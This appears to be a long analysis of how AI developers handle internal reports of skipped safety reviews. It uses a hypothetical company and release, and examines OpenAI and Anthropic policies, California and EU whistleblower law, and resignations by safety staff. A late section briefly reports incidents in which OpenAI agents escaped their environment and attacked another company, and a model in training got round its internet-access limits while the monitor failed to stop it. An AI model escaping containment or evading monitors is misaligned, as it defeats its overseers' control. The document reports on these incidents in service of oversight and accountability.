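NAVEX publishes yearly averages that other companies use to judge their own hotlines. It sells hotlines and software for managing reports, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In its *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), the median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record and almost 5% more than the year before. The data come from 4,052 customers and 2.37 million reports.

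Morrison (2026), in *Benchmarking*, notes that NAVEX's benchmark includes only organisations that received at least 10 reports in the year. At the median rate, an organisation needs about 600 employees to reach 10 reports. A company of 100 people qualifies only if it receives 10 reports per 100 employees, about six times the median. So the benchmark probably overstates how much people report, especially in small companies.

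If Larkfield has 3,000 employees, the median rate would mean about 50 reports a year. These could concern anything from harassment to stolen laptops, so receiving 50 doesn't show that staff would report a skipped safety test. To learn whether they would, Larkfield would need to count reports about safety reviews separately and compare them with the number of people who work on those reviews.

The substantiation rate, or the share of investigated reports that hold up, is closer to what an auditor wants to know. NAVEX found that these rates "moderated slightly" in 2025. ASIC saw large differences between companies. Rates also vary by the subject of the report. In NAVEX's data for 2024, investigators substantiated only 18% of reports of retaliation worldwide, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*.

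Some of the other 82% may have been true. A worker may know that her manager stopped inviting her to meetings after she complained, but find it hard to prove why. An investigator who can't determine whether a report is true records it as unsubstantiated, along with the reports that were plainly wrong. Suppose Larkfield investigates ten reports, confirms four, disproves three and can't settle the rest. Its substantiation rate is 40%, but the share of reports that were true could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

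Safety reports would face the same problem to different degrees. An investigator can confirm a missing test from the job log in an afternoon, but a report that a colleague tested the wrong variant may depend on two people's conflicting accounts. Investigators would substantiate the second kind less often even if those reports were true just as often. Substantiation also depends on who investigates. A company that lets the release team investigate complaints about its own release could have a very low substantiation rate despite a serious problem.

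Anonymous reports made up 56% of all reports at Safecall, another hotline provider, according to Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026). Only 14% of the tips that revealed frauds in ACFE's survey were anonymous. Anonymous reports may lead to a proven fraud less often, perhaps because an investigator can't easily go back with questions. But ACFE also counts tips made in person to a supervisor, which are hardly ever anonymous, so much of the gap could come from how people report. To separate these explanations, a hotline provider would have to compare named and anonymous reports that make the same kind of allegation through the same channel.

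Anonymity isn't a sign that a report is false. In the class action study, the 2009 manuscript gives the share of employees who hid their identities when they revealed frauds as 45% in one place and 37% in another. These employees were hiding from real risks, and their allegations were strong enough to pass the economists' filters.

### Employee reviews as a warning

Employees who never file a report may still complain in public, for example on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate and review their employers. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares Glassdoor ratings with later findings of financial misconduct. It reports that a company's overall rating fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the years of misconduct, before the public knew. The drop was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as headquarters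 and those more likely to be managers. These employees would probably know about the misconduct, which makes it more believable that the misconduct caused the drop.

A drop of 0.20 standard deviations is a weak signal on its own. Suppose a regulator flags companies with ratings below a cutoff, set so that 10% of honest companies fall below it. If ratings follow a bell curve and misconduct lowers them by 0.20 standard deviations, about 14% of the companies committing misconduct would also be flagged. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Out of 1,000 companies, the regulator would then flag about 14 of the 100 guilty ones and 90 of the 900 honest ones. About 13% of the flagged companies would be guilty, only slightly more than the 10% expected from picking at random.

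A regulator could do better by comparing each company with its own past ratings, or by reading what employees write. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) applied statistical methods to the text of Glassdoor reviews. They argue that misconduct, and the lax controls and culture behind it, are often widely known among employees. One of their examples is Wells Fargo, the bank caught in 2016 opening two million fake accounts. They conclude that the text of reviews can provide useful measures of misconduct risk. An auditor could use such a measure to decide which of hundreds of companies to examine first, but couldn't learn from it which rule someone broke.

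The method suits misconduct that many employees see. Opening two million fake accounts takes a lot of people, whereas only two or three might know about a skipped cyber test. If all 3,000 Larkfield employees rated the company, and the 20 who test models were upset enough to give it two stars instead of four, the average would fall by about 0.01 stars. Researchers also need many companies to find a pattern like this, and only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. For a developer, reading the few reviews that mention testing would make more sense than tracking the average.

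### What departures add

An employee who leaves and then speaks out may have reported the problem earlier. In the class action study, leaving was often a consequence of reporting, and most of the named employees lost their jobs or saw their roles shrink after they came forward. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. If a tester leaves Larkfield in June and criticises it in July, an auditor should ask whether she reported anything before she left. A dated internal report would be better evidence than the resignation, because she would have written it before any dispute over her departure.

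Among the named employees, 29% had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had fired these employees for reporting internally or whether the employees had gone public in revenge for being fired. But their allegations had passed the same filters as the others, so a grudge is a reason to check a former employee's claim rather than to dismiss it.

Many people who know about misconduct probably leave without saying anything. From Watkins's experience at Enron, the economists infer that an employee best protects her reputation by changing jobs quickly and not blowing the whistle. A quiet resignation could therefore mean that she saw misconduct, or just as easily that she got a better offer. An exit interview might reveal the reason, but someone whose manager ordered a shortcut may not want to describe it to the company that still employs the manager.

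An executive's departure can also reveal misconduct by bringing in a successor who uncovers it. The great majority of the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves followed either a change of management or a crisis that forced a major restructuring. New managers have less reason to protect their predecessors' decisions, and they need to know what they have taken on. If Larkfield's head of safety leaves, her successor may learn more from the old review files than outsiders learn from her farewell post.

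A developer could test whether departures predict skipped reviews by counting how many people left the testing team in the three months before and after each release, then having someone independent check the logs for every release, including those with no departures. An auditor who checks only the releases that people resigned over may find many missing tests, but she won't learn whether they were more common in those releases than in others.

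## Reporting channels at AI developers and the laws behind them

A tester who finds that someone skipped a safety test can report it without resigning. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the rules for their internal reporting channels, and laws in California and the European Union protect some of the people who use them. A report's value as evidence depends largely on whether the person who receives it checks the test logs and whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

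### One report at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a dispute over exit agreements that restricted what former staff could say. It published a much longer version in January 2026. Suppose Larkfield has copied the new version, and on Monday 11 May, three days before Heron 4's release, a tester finds that nobody has run the cyber tests.

Under the policy, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports from employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors should go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. Under the same rule, a contractor who saw Larkfield's staff skip a test could go straight to Larkfield. Someone who left in April has less to rely on, because OpenAI mentions former employees only in an appendix for EU countries, where the law requires it to protect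 them.

An OpenAI tester who knows that safety tests weren't run can tell her manager or the Compliance team. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance send questions back. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but this protects her less if only three people knew about the missing tests.

Larkfield then has to decide what kind of report this is. OpenAI investigates misconduct, which includes breaking a law and intentionally breaking a company policy on AI safety. It handles "AI Safety Concerns" through a review that it says is not a formal investigation, and its examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. A skipped cyber test could count as misconduct or only as a safety concern, depending on whether someone meant to break the rule. The tester can see that the job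 log is empty, but she may not know why, and someone would have to read messages and interview her manager to find out. So the company may need evidence of intent before it opens the investigation that could find that evidence.

If Larkfield treats the report as a misconduct case, it aims to acknowledge it by Wednesday 13 May. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, typically to Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to find out whether anyone broke a law or a policy. He then discusses his findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the tester gets an update by 10 June. Even if Larkfield meets every deadline, the untested Heron 4 has been on sale for almost four weeks by then,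 because nothing in the policy requires Larkfield to delay a release while a report is open.

If Larkfield treats the report as a safety concern, Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can close the matter as a business decision, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review. Asking who decided and what they knew makes more sense in a dispute over whether a model is too dangerous to release than when a test is missing. Even if Larkfield's chief executive approved the release knowing that the cyber tests never ran, the framework would still have required them.

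A report may never reach the board. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of alleged misconduct, depending on how serious it is, and Compliance decides whether to escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee. A director who has heard nothing can't tell whether nobody reported a problem or Compliance dealt with it without telling the board.

The earlier version (OpenAI, 2024) was weaker in most respects. It treated concerns about launches as business matters and referred them to the teams in charge, which for Heron 4 could mean the team that skipped the test. People who raised concerns were not assured of hearing the result, and OpenAI asked them not to investigate on their own. But the earlier list of reportable concerns included violations of company policies on safe testing and did not mention intent. An employee who finds an accidental omission now has a clearer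 place to report it, but possibly a weaker claim to an investigation.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their policies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, the new version addresses eight at least partly and is the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way, so the recommendations can't be credited with all of the changes. AIWI also found that the policy describes no way to appeal, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. If Compliance wrongly concludes that the cyber tests were optional, the Heron 4 tester has no obvious way to challenge that conclusion inside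 the company.

### When the company's lawyers handle the report

If the tester takes her report to Larkfield's legal team, and a regulator asks in September whether Larkfield tested Heron 4 properly, the same team has to answer for the company. The lawyers then have a reason to read her report as narrowly as they can. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late-2025 article, identified this conflict at OpenAI, whose channels then ran through its legal team. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government.

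The conflict can also limit who sees the evidence. Lawyers can often keep their communications with a client confidential under attorney-client privilege, even in a lawsuit. AIWI points out that OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. Larkfield's lawyers could write a memo in June confirming that the cyber tests never ran, and the tester and outside auditors might never see it.

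OpenAI's revised policy reduces this problem by putting Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and the review of concerns. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, though, and OpenAI (2026) lists Legal among the teams that handle potential violations in its announcement of the policy. AIWI found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

Lawyers can help, since they know which lapses break the law, and a good one would tell the chief executive that an untested model is a liability. But someone outside the legal team should establish the facts. If an engineer who doesn't work on releases pulls the job log and lists the missing tests, the board and an auditor can use that record whatever the lawyers later argue.

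Staff also have reason to fear retaliation if they report internally. AIWI says in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, involved people who had first reported inside their companies. A high share is expected, because most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75% of those who won SEC awards in 2021. If the two groups were comparable, internal reporters would be roughly six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. They aren't fully comparable, because award winners are unusually successful whistleblowers. Still, some difference makes sense, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

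### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its framework

Anthropic's rules are more favourable to someone reporting a skipped step. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, took effect on 8 July. The company commits to promptly investigating any report of potential noncompliance, documenting what it finds and correcting the problem if the report is substantiated. The breach doesn't have to be intentional. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names.

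If Larkfield used these rules, its board would hear about the Heron 4 report within about three months, because directors receive quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". A substantiated report that involved a material safety risk would go to the board promptly, and the company could also make it public. Anthropic's framework sets no deadline for replying to the person who made the report.

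Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a conflict of interest because the same person approves releases, interprets the policy, and receives reports that someone broke it. At Larkfield, an officer with the same duties could approve Heron 4 on Thursday, receive a complaint on Friday that nobody had run the cyber tests, and then decide that the policy hadn't required them.

Anthropic has two safeguards against this. Staff can choose another recipient, and the options must include at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the tester may not realise that her report concerns his conduct, because she knows only that the tests are missing, not that he approved the release after someone told him they were missing.

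The board member might also be an executive. Anthropic published a separate policy for these reports in December 2025. According to AIWI, the policy sent complaints about the officer to the company's president. That would satisfy the newer rule if the president sits on the board, but the complaint might still not reach anyone outside management.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers check directly for bypassed steps and don't assess whether the company's safety decisions were good. They could also learn how well the reporting channel works. If they found five missed steps and staff had reported only one, Anthropic would know that staff hadn't noticed the other four or hadn't been willing to report them.

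Anthropic employees can check some of the company's public claims themselves. The company shares its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who have regular clearance. Before July, all of those staff were supposed to get the full version. Anthropic narrowed access to protect highly sensitive information, but fewer people can now spot a misleading redaction.

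Anthropic's reporting channel covers only some kinds of problems. AIWI calls the December policy partial because Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Missing a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmaps also isn't noncompliance, because the company describes those goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. A former tester might not be able to use the channel because Anthropic offers it to "staff", but the company says it won't impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage her from raising safety concerns in public.

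### The missing numbers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, lists each of them only as having disclosed that it has a policy. Outsiders therefore don't know who at these companies would investigate a report of a skipped test, or whether the board would hear about it. A company could have an excellent policy that only its staff can read, but AIWI's interviews suggest that many staff at AI developers don't know or understand their company's rules. One employee told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about them. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower group.

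None of the six developers that AIWI rates, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, publishes what happens to the reports it receives. Nobody outside these companies therefore knows how many reports of skipped safety reviews they have received, or how many they have confirmed. NAVEX publishes hotline benchmarks for other industries, but without a developer's own figures there is nothing to compare with them. Publishing such figures is not unusual. In a 2024 Dutch study that AIWI cites, 54% of 70 companies publish statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

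Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, in a review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic informally shared some information on how much staff used its reporting channel. In its December policy, it also promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews.

A few cases have come to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an outside tip that reached Anthropic in April 2026. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. This shows that Anthropic can act quickly on a tip, but this one came from outside and concerned misuse of access, not a missing test. The case doesn't show how many tips the company dismissed.

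In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models, members of Congress asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. The letter, published by the Office of Representative Casar, lists this among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully. A yes would show that someone had foreseen the danger, but a no would prove less, since people may have noticed the risk without reporting it.

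The most useful figure would be how often a report led someone to fix the problem in time. Suppose Larkfield confirms five reports of missing steps in a year, and in two of those cases staff ran the missing tests before release. Those two cases would be the best evidence that the channel prevents harm, but a substantiation rate wouldn't count them separately. Publishing numbers this small could expose the reporters, so Larkfield might give the details only to an outside reviewer and publish totals covering several years.

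### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to AIWI, they must update the reporter every month during an investigation and report on whistleblowing to officers and directors every quarter. They must also have a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI's revised policy doesn't explicitly include the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the separate process, though the company may do these things in practice. If Larkfield followed the law, the tester who reported on 11 May would get an update by 11 June, and another each month until the investigation ended.

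SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who puts the model on the servers might not. OpenAI's policy doesn't limit who may use its anonymous channel, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats every employee as covered. Staff outside the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a suspected violation of law. Contractors have less protection. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition of "employee" that included them, but SB 53 dropped it, as Transformer notes. SB 53 also doesn't mention former staff.

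SB 53 makes some breaches of a company's own framework reportable. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so breaching it violates the law. This applies only to the document a company uses to meet this requirement. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An employee who reports a breach of either company's better-known document may therefore be describing something the law doesn't forbid.

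The two OpenAI documents overlap, but the one for California is less specific about testing. It commits the company to running a suite of tests before deploying a model, and the risks it covers include cyberattacks, but it doesn't specify which variant of the model testers must use. If Larkfield had copied this document too, and Heron 4 were large enough for SB 53 to apply, different complaints would probably fare as follows.

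| Complaint about Heron 4 | Handling under OpenAI's reporting policy | Breach of the framework required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager deliberately cancelled the cyber tests | Misconduct investigation | Yes |
| Staff forgot to run the cyber tests | Misconduct investigation if the company accepts that the lapse broke the law; otherwise a safety review | Yes |
| A tester used the variant that refuses dangerous requests | Misconduct investigation if she did it deliberately; otherwise probably a safety review | Unclear |
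| Staff had four days for tests that took three weeks last time | Safety review | No, if they ran every required test |
| The chief executive released the model against the advisory group's recommendation | Safety review | Probably not, because the group only advises |

When a test is forgotten, the document a tester cites can affect how OpenAI handles her report. OpenAI counts any violation of law as misconduct, whether or not anyone intended it, so she has a strong argument for a full investigation if she can point to the framework required by SB 53. If she cites only the Preparedness Framework, she may get a review that isn't a formal investigation. The distinction between the two documents could also cause trouble at Anthropic, which describes its anonymous channel as one for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its staff may have another way to report breaches of its compliance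 framework, but the company's public description doesn't mention one.

Staff can also report a serious danger even if the company has followed its framework. The threshold is high because the law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Without the cyber test, nobody has checked whether Heron 4 could cause harm on that scale, so the tester has a stronger case for reporting the skipped review as a breach of the framework than as a serious danger.

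She can take her report to the California Attorney General instead of Larkfield. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of such reports. These will be the first official figures on AI whistleblowing in the state, but they won't include reports that stayed inside a company. If the total combines all developers and all kinds of complaint, readers won't be able to tell how many people reported a skipped test.

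### Europe and the rest of the United States

European law protects a wider range of people. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers former employees, contractors, subcontractors, job applicants and people who help someone make a report. If the Heron 4 tester had worked for Larkfield in Dublin and left in April, she would still be protected, whereas in California her position would be uncertain. Transformer describes an online tool, available since November 2025, that would let her report securely to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models.

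The tester's report must concern a breach of EU law, and a breach of the company's own framework doesn't automatically qualify. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Many do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework. OpenAI publishes a summary of its own as the Frontier Governance Framework. A skipped cyber test would therefore be good evidence of a breach of the act, but Larkfield could argue that it had met its duties in another way. The tester wouldn't have to win that argument to be protected. OpenAI's appendix for the EU covers good-faith reports even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

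The United States has no comparable national law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026, when AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy. Transformer had described the bill as unlikely to pass soon, partly because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the definition of risk in such a law would be crucial. If the law protected only reports of law-breaking, it might not help someone who believed that a model could cause a catastrophe without breaking any law.

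Until Congress acts, federal protection for people who report AI safety problems depends on whether the problem falls under a law written for another purpose. If Larkfield told investors that it had tested Heron 4 fully, a tester who knew otherwise might have a case under securities law. She would need to report to the SEC to be covered by the retaliation protections of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, because the Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty that they don't cover people who report only inside their company.

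Some state laws that weren't written for AI would also help. New York's general whistleblower law and the Illinois Whistleblower Act both protect employees who report law-breaking or a substantial and specific danger to the public, and New York's also covers former employees and independent contractors. Under either law, a worker who knows only that her employer broke a voluntary safety framework would still have to connect the breach to a law or to such a danger.

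### Trade secrets

The Information, a technology news site, has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and it eventually backed SB 1047 while criticising that bill's whistleblower provisions. OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. Citing national security, it forbids current and former staff to reveal secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

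The worry is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. To prove that a colleague ran the cyber tests on the wrong variant, the tester might want to hand over the test questions and the model's answers. A rival could learn from these how Larkfield evaluates its models, or they could help a criminal break into a computer system. But she can make the allegation without them by naming only the test, the model version and the week, which wouldn't help a rival much.

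AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because these describe procedures and contain no valuable technology. This is a good argument for publishing policies, and yearly totals of reports needn't contain secrets either, but it does less to reassure a company worried about what staff might give a regulator. Federal trade secret law has partly addressed that problem since 2016 by protecting a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who posts the same secret online, and it may not help if the employer violated only a voluntary framework.

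Going to the press is riskier, even in Europe. Under the directive, the Heron 4 tester would generally have to report to Larkfield or an authority first, and could go public if nobody took appropriate action in time. She could go public straight away if she reasonably believed that the public was in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the logs.

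## Public statements by departing safety staff

Some safety staff have publicly explained their resignations, including Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic. In the remarks that made their resignations news, none of the six said that staff had skipped a required step before a particular release, though the press often treats such exits as evidence that a company's safety work has broken down.

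Two of the job titles below mention Superalignment or AGI. OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

| Person, role and date | Access to reviews | What the person said about reviews | Kind of claim | Company's reply |
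|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI, May 2024 | Senior, but his team did long-term research | Safety processes came second to products; he named no review | Disagreement, with some pressure | Chief executive Sam Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do |
| Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI, October 2024 | Advised the company on its readiness | OpenAI isn't ready for AGI; he named no review | Disagreement | OpenAI supported his move to independent research |
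| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic, February 2026 | Studied protections against misuse | He felt pressure to set aside what mattered most; he named no review | Disagreement | — |
| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist, OpenAI, February 2026 | No evident role in reviews | Nothing; she objected to advertising in ChatGPT | Disagreement | Ads will carry labels and won't influence answers |
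| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic, September 2026 | Helped to train models; no evident role in reviewing them | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly; he named no review | Disagreement, with a forecast of catastrophe | — |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead, OpenAI, October 2026 | Helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw 12 launch reports | Launches follow each other too fast for proper care; he named no skipped step | Disagreement, with some pressure | OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down |

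### Five statements that name no review

Of the first five, Leike came closest to describing a failure of process. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his complaint that the company's safety culture and processes had suffered. "Processes" could include the review of a new model, but it could equally mean research planning or how managers set priorities.

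His complaint that his team lacked computing power is more specific. *End of an Era*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reports that OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power and that the team never got it. OpenAI's usage records could confirm or refute this in a day. But the promise was for research on future systems, so the people testing that year's models may have had all the computing power they needed even if Superalignment did not.

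Brundage's departure was friendlier. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, which disbanded its AGI readiness team as he left. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that readiness would depend on how the safety culture developed, on regulation and on several other factors. He called recent additions to the board steps in the right direction and hoped to publish a paper with the company. Obsolete summarizes his view on whether OpenAI was ready for AGI as a plain no. OpenAI could complete every test in its framework and still be unready in his sense, because the framework is used to judge whether one model is safe enough to release, while Brundage was asking whether the company could cope with a technology that didn't exist yet.

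According to Tech Brew (2026), Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He may have meant deadlines, such as a tester getting four days for three weeks of work, or the difficulty of living by one's values in any ambitious organisation. The second reading is plausible because his letter also discussed crises well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. An auditor would need to ask him what he meant before using the remark as evidence.

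Hitzig resigned over advertising because she feared that OpenAI was building a business that would eventually reward it for breaking its promises about ads, and that it would break them. If she is right, researchers could one day show it by comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without a paying sponsor, but they would learn nothing from this about tests for dangerous abilities.

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Both remarks concern attitudes. He worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and most of a safety review happens later. He might have known which version of a model was the latest and so been able to spot that testers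 had used an older one, but these remarks don't suggest that he did.

### What Robinson could see

Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He therefore knew what the rules required, and for each of those launches he saw at least a summary of what the testers said they had done.

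The report writer is his nearest counterpart at Larkfield. If nobody had run the cyber tests on Heron 4, the writer would have an empty chapter and have to ask someone for the scores. But if the tests had been run on the wrong variant and the score looked normal, he would print it. He also might never hear that a model had been labelled a minor update or that a monitor had been turned on late.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson as a link between the teams that build the models and the interested public. He isn't a programmer or a data scientist. People in his position hear a lot, and a worried tester might well confide in the person who will write up her results. But he was best placed to notice omissions that left gaps in the paperwork, and would have depended on colleagues to tell him about the others.

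Robinson's role could also have made some omissions awkward to reveal. If a published report described a test that never ran, for example, he would have been exposing a false statement in a report he had overseen.

### What he said about OpenAI

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He thinks this worked for chatbots but is too dangerous for AI agents that act on their own. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that people must look "deeper than specific rules or new laws". On this view, OpenAI could fully comply with its framework and still be careless.

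Some of Robinson's remarks come closer to describing particular decisions. He told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models while it went on training and deploying them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). This does not amount to a claim that executives overruled the safety reviewers, because OpenAI published the warnings itself and its framework allows the release of a dangerous model with adequate safeguards. To make that claim, Robinson would have had to say that the Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and that leadership went ahead.

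He also told Klein that the pace was frenetic and that staff were close to exhaustion. This is partly a claim about pressure, though he didn't tie it to any one review. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, drawing on Business Insider, adds that his colleagues were so busy developing and testing systems that they had little time for fundamental changes, so the work he says they neglected was reform. Tired testers are more likely to forget steps, so his account is a reason to look for forgotten steps in the busiest months, but it doesn't establish that there were any.

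Robinson's most concrete evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company was running them in and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI improved its security, then reported that a model in training had got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a detailed Hebrew summary of Robinson's essay. He also cites Anthropic's admission that incorrect settings had accidentally disabled some of its safeguards.

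A control failed in each of these cases, but that doesn't settle whether anyone bypassed a review. For example, it was a bypass if OpenAI's rules required an engineer to test the automatic shutdown before the training run and she never did, but not if she tested it and it broke the next day. The shutdown system's test record would show which happened, though Robinson's argument doesn't depend on it. The two companies had also disclosed these failures themselves, so his essay gave readers an insider's explanation of events they could already have known about.

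That explanation is more useful to an auditor than the general complaint about culture. In an interview with NPR, the American public radio network, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson compared AI developers with an airport. He said a tired mechanic may check the wrong box, but other safeguards prevent that mistake from causing a disaster. He believes that AI developers don't yet have such backups. If he is right, an accidentally skipped test is more likely to go unnoticed through release, because no later check would catch it.

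A developer could check this without waiting for a real mistake. Larkfield's auditor could set up a practice release, delete the cyber scores and see who notices. If the report writer, the advisory group and the engineer at the servers each stop the release independently, Robinson's criticism wouldn't apply to that step at Larkfield. If the practice release reaches final approval with no scores, one forgetful tester is enough for a release to get that far without them. The auditor would learn little about what happens when a manager deliberately overrides the process, since he could tell all three to carry on.

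### The accusation he didn't make

The coverage of Robinson's essay contains no claim that OpenAI skipped a required step. This includes the long passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the Globes summary and his interview with NPR. An allegation that OpenAI had released a model without a required test would have been the biggest news in the essay, so it's hard to believe that every reporter missed it.

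Robinson's account is mildly reassuring about the 12 launches. He wanted to persuade readers that OpenAI is careless, and a flagrant omission from one of his own reports would have been a better example than the well-known accidents he used. His choice suggests that he either knew of no such omission or didn't feel free to describe it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he also wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices". He would be less likely to write that if he had seen them fake a test, but he might well write it if they had only forgotten to run one.

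He might not have felt free to write about a missing test. OpenAI's secrecy rules bind former staff too, and a magazine essay isn't obviously protected by law. Mint reports that the company had recently dismissed three researchers over violations involving sensitive information. Justified or not, those dismissals would make a departing employee more cautious. He could have named a missing test without revealing how it worked, but he would have been accusing identifiable colleagues, and a careful lawyer might have advised him to leave it out. He could also have told a board member or the California Attorney General privately, and the public might not know.

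Robinson's essay calls for AI developers to run like nuclear power plants. Someone who thinks developers' whole approach is wrong may see one missed test as a distraction, so Robinson might consider a list of breaches irrelevant even if he had one.

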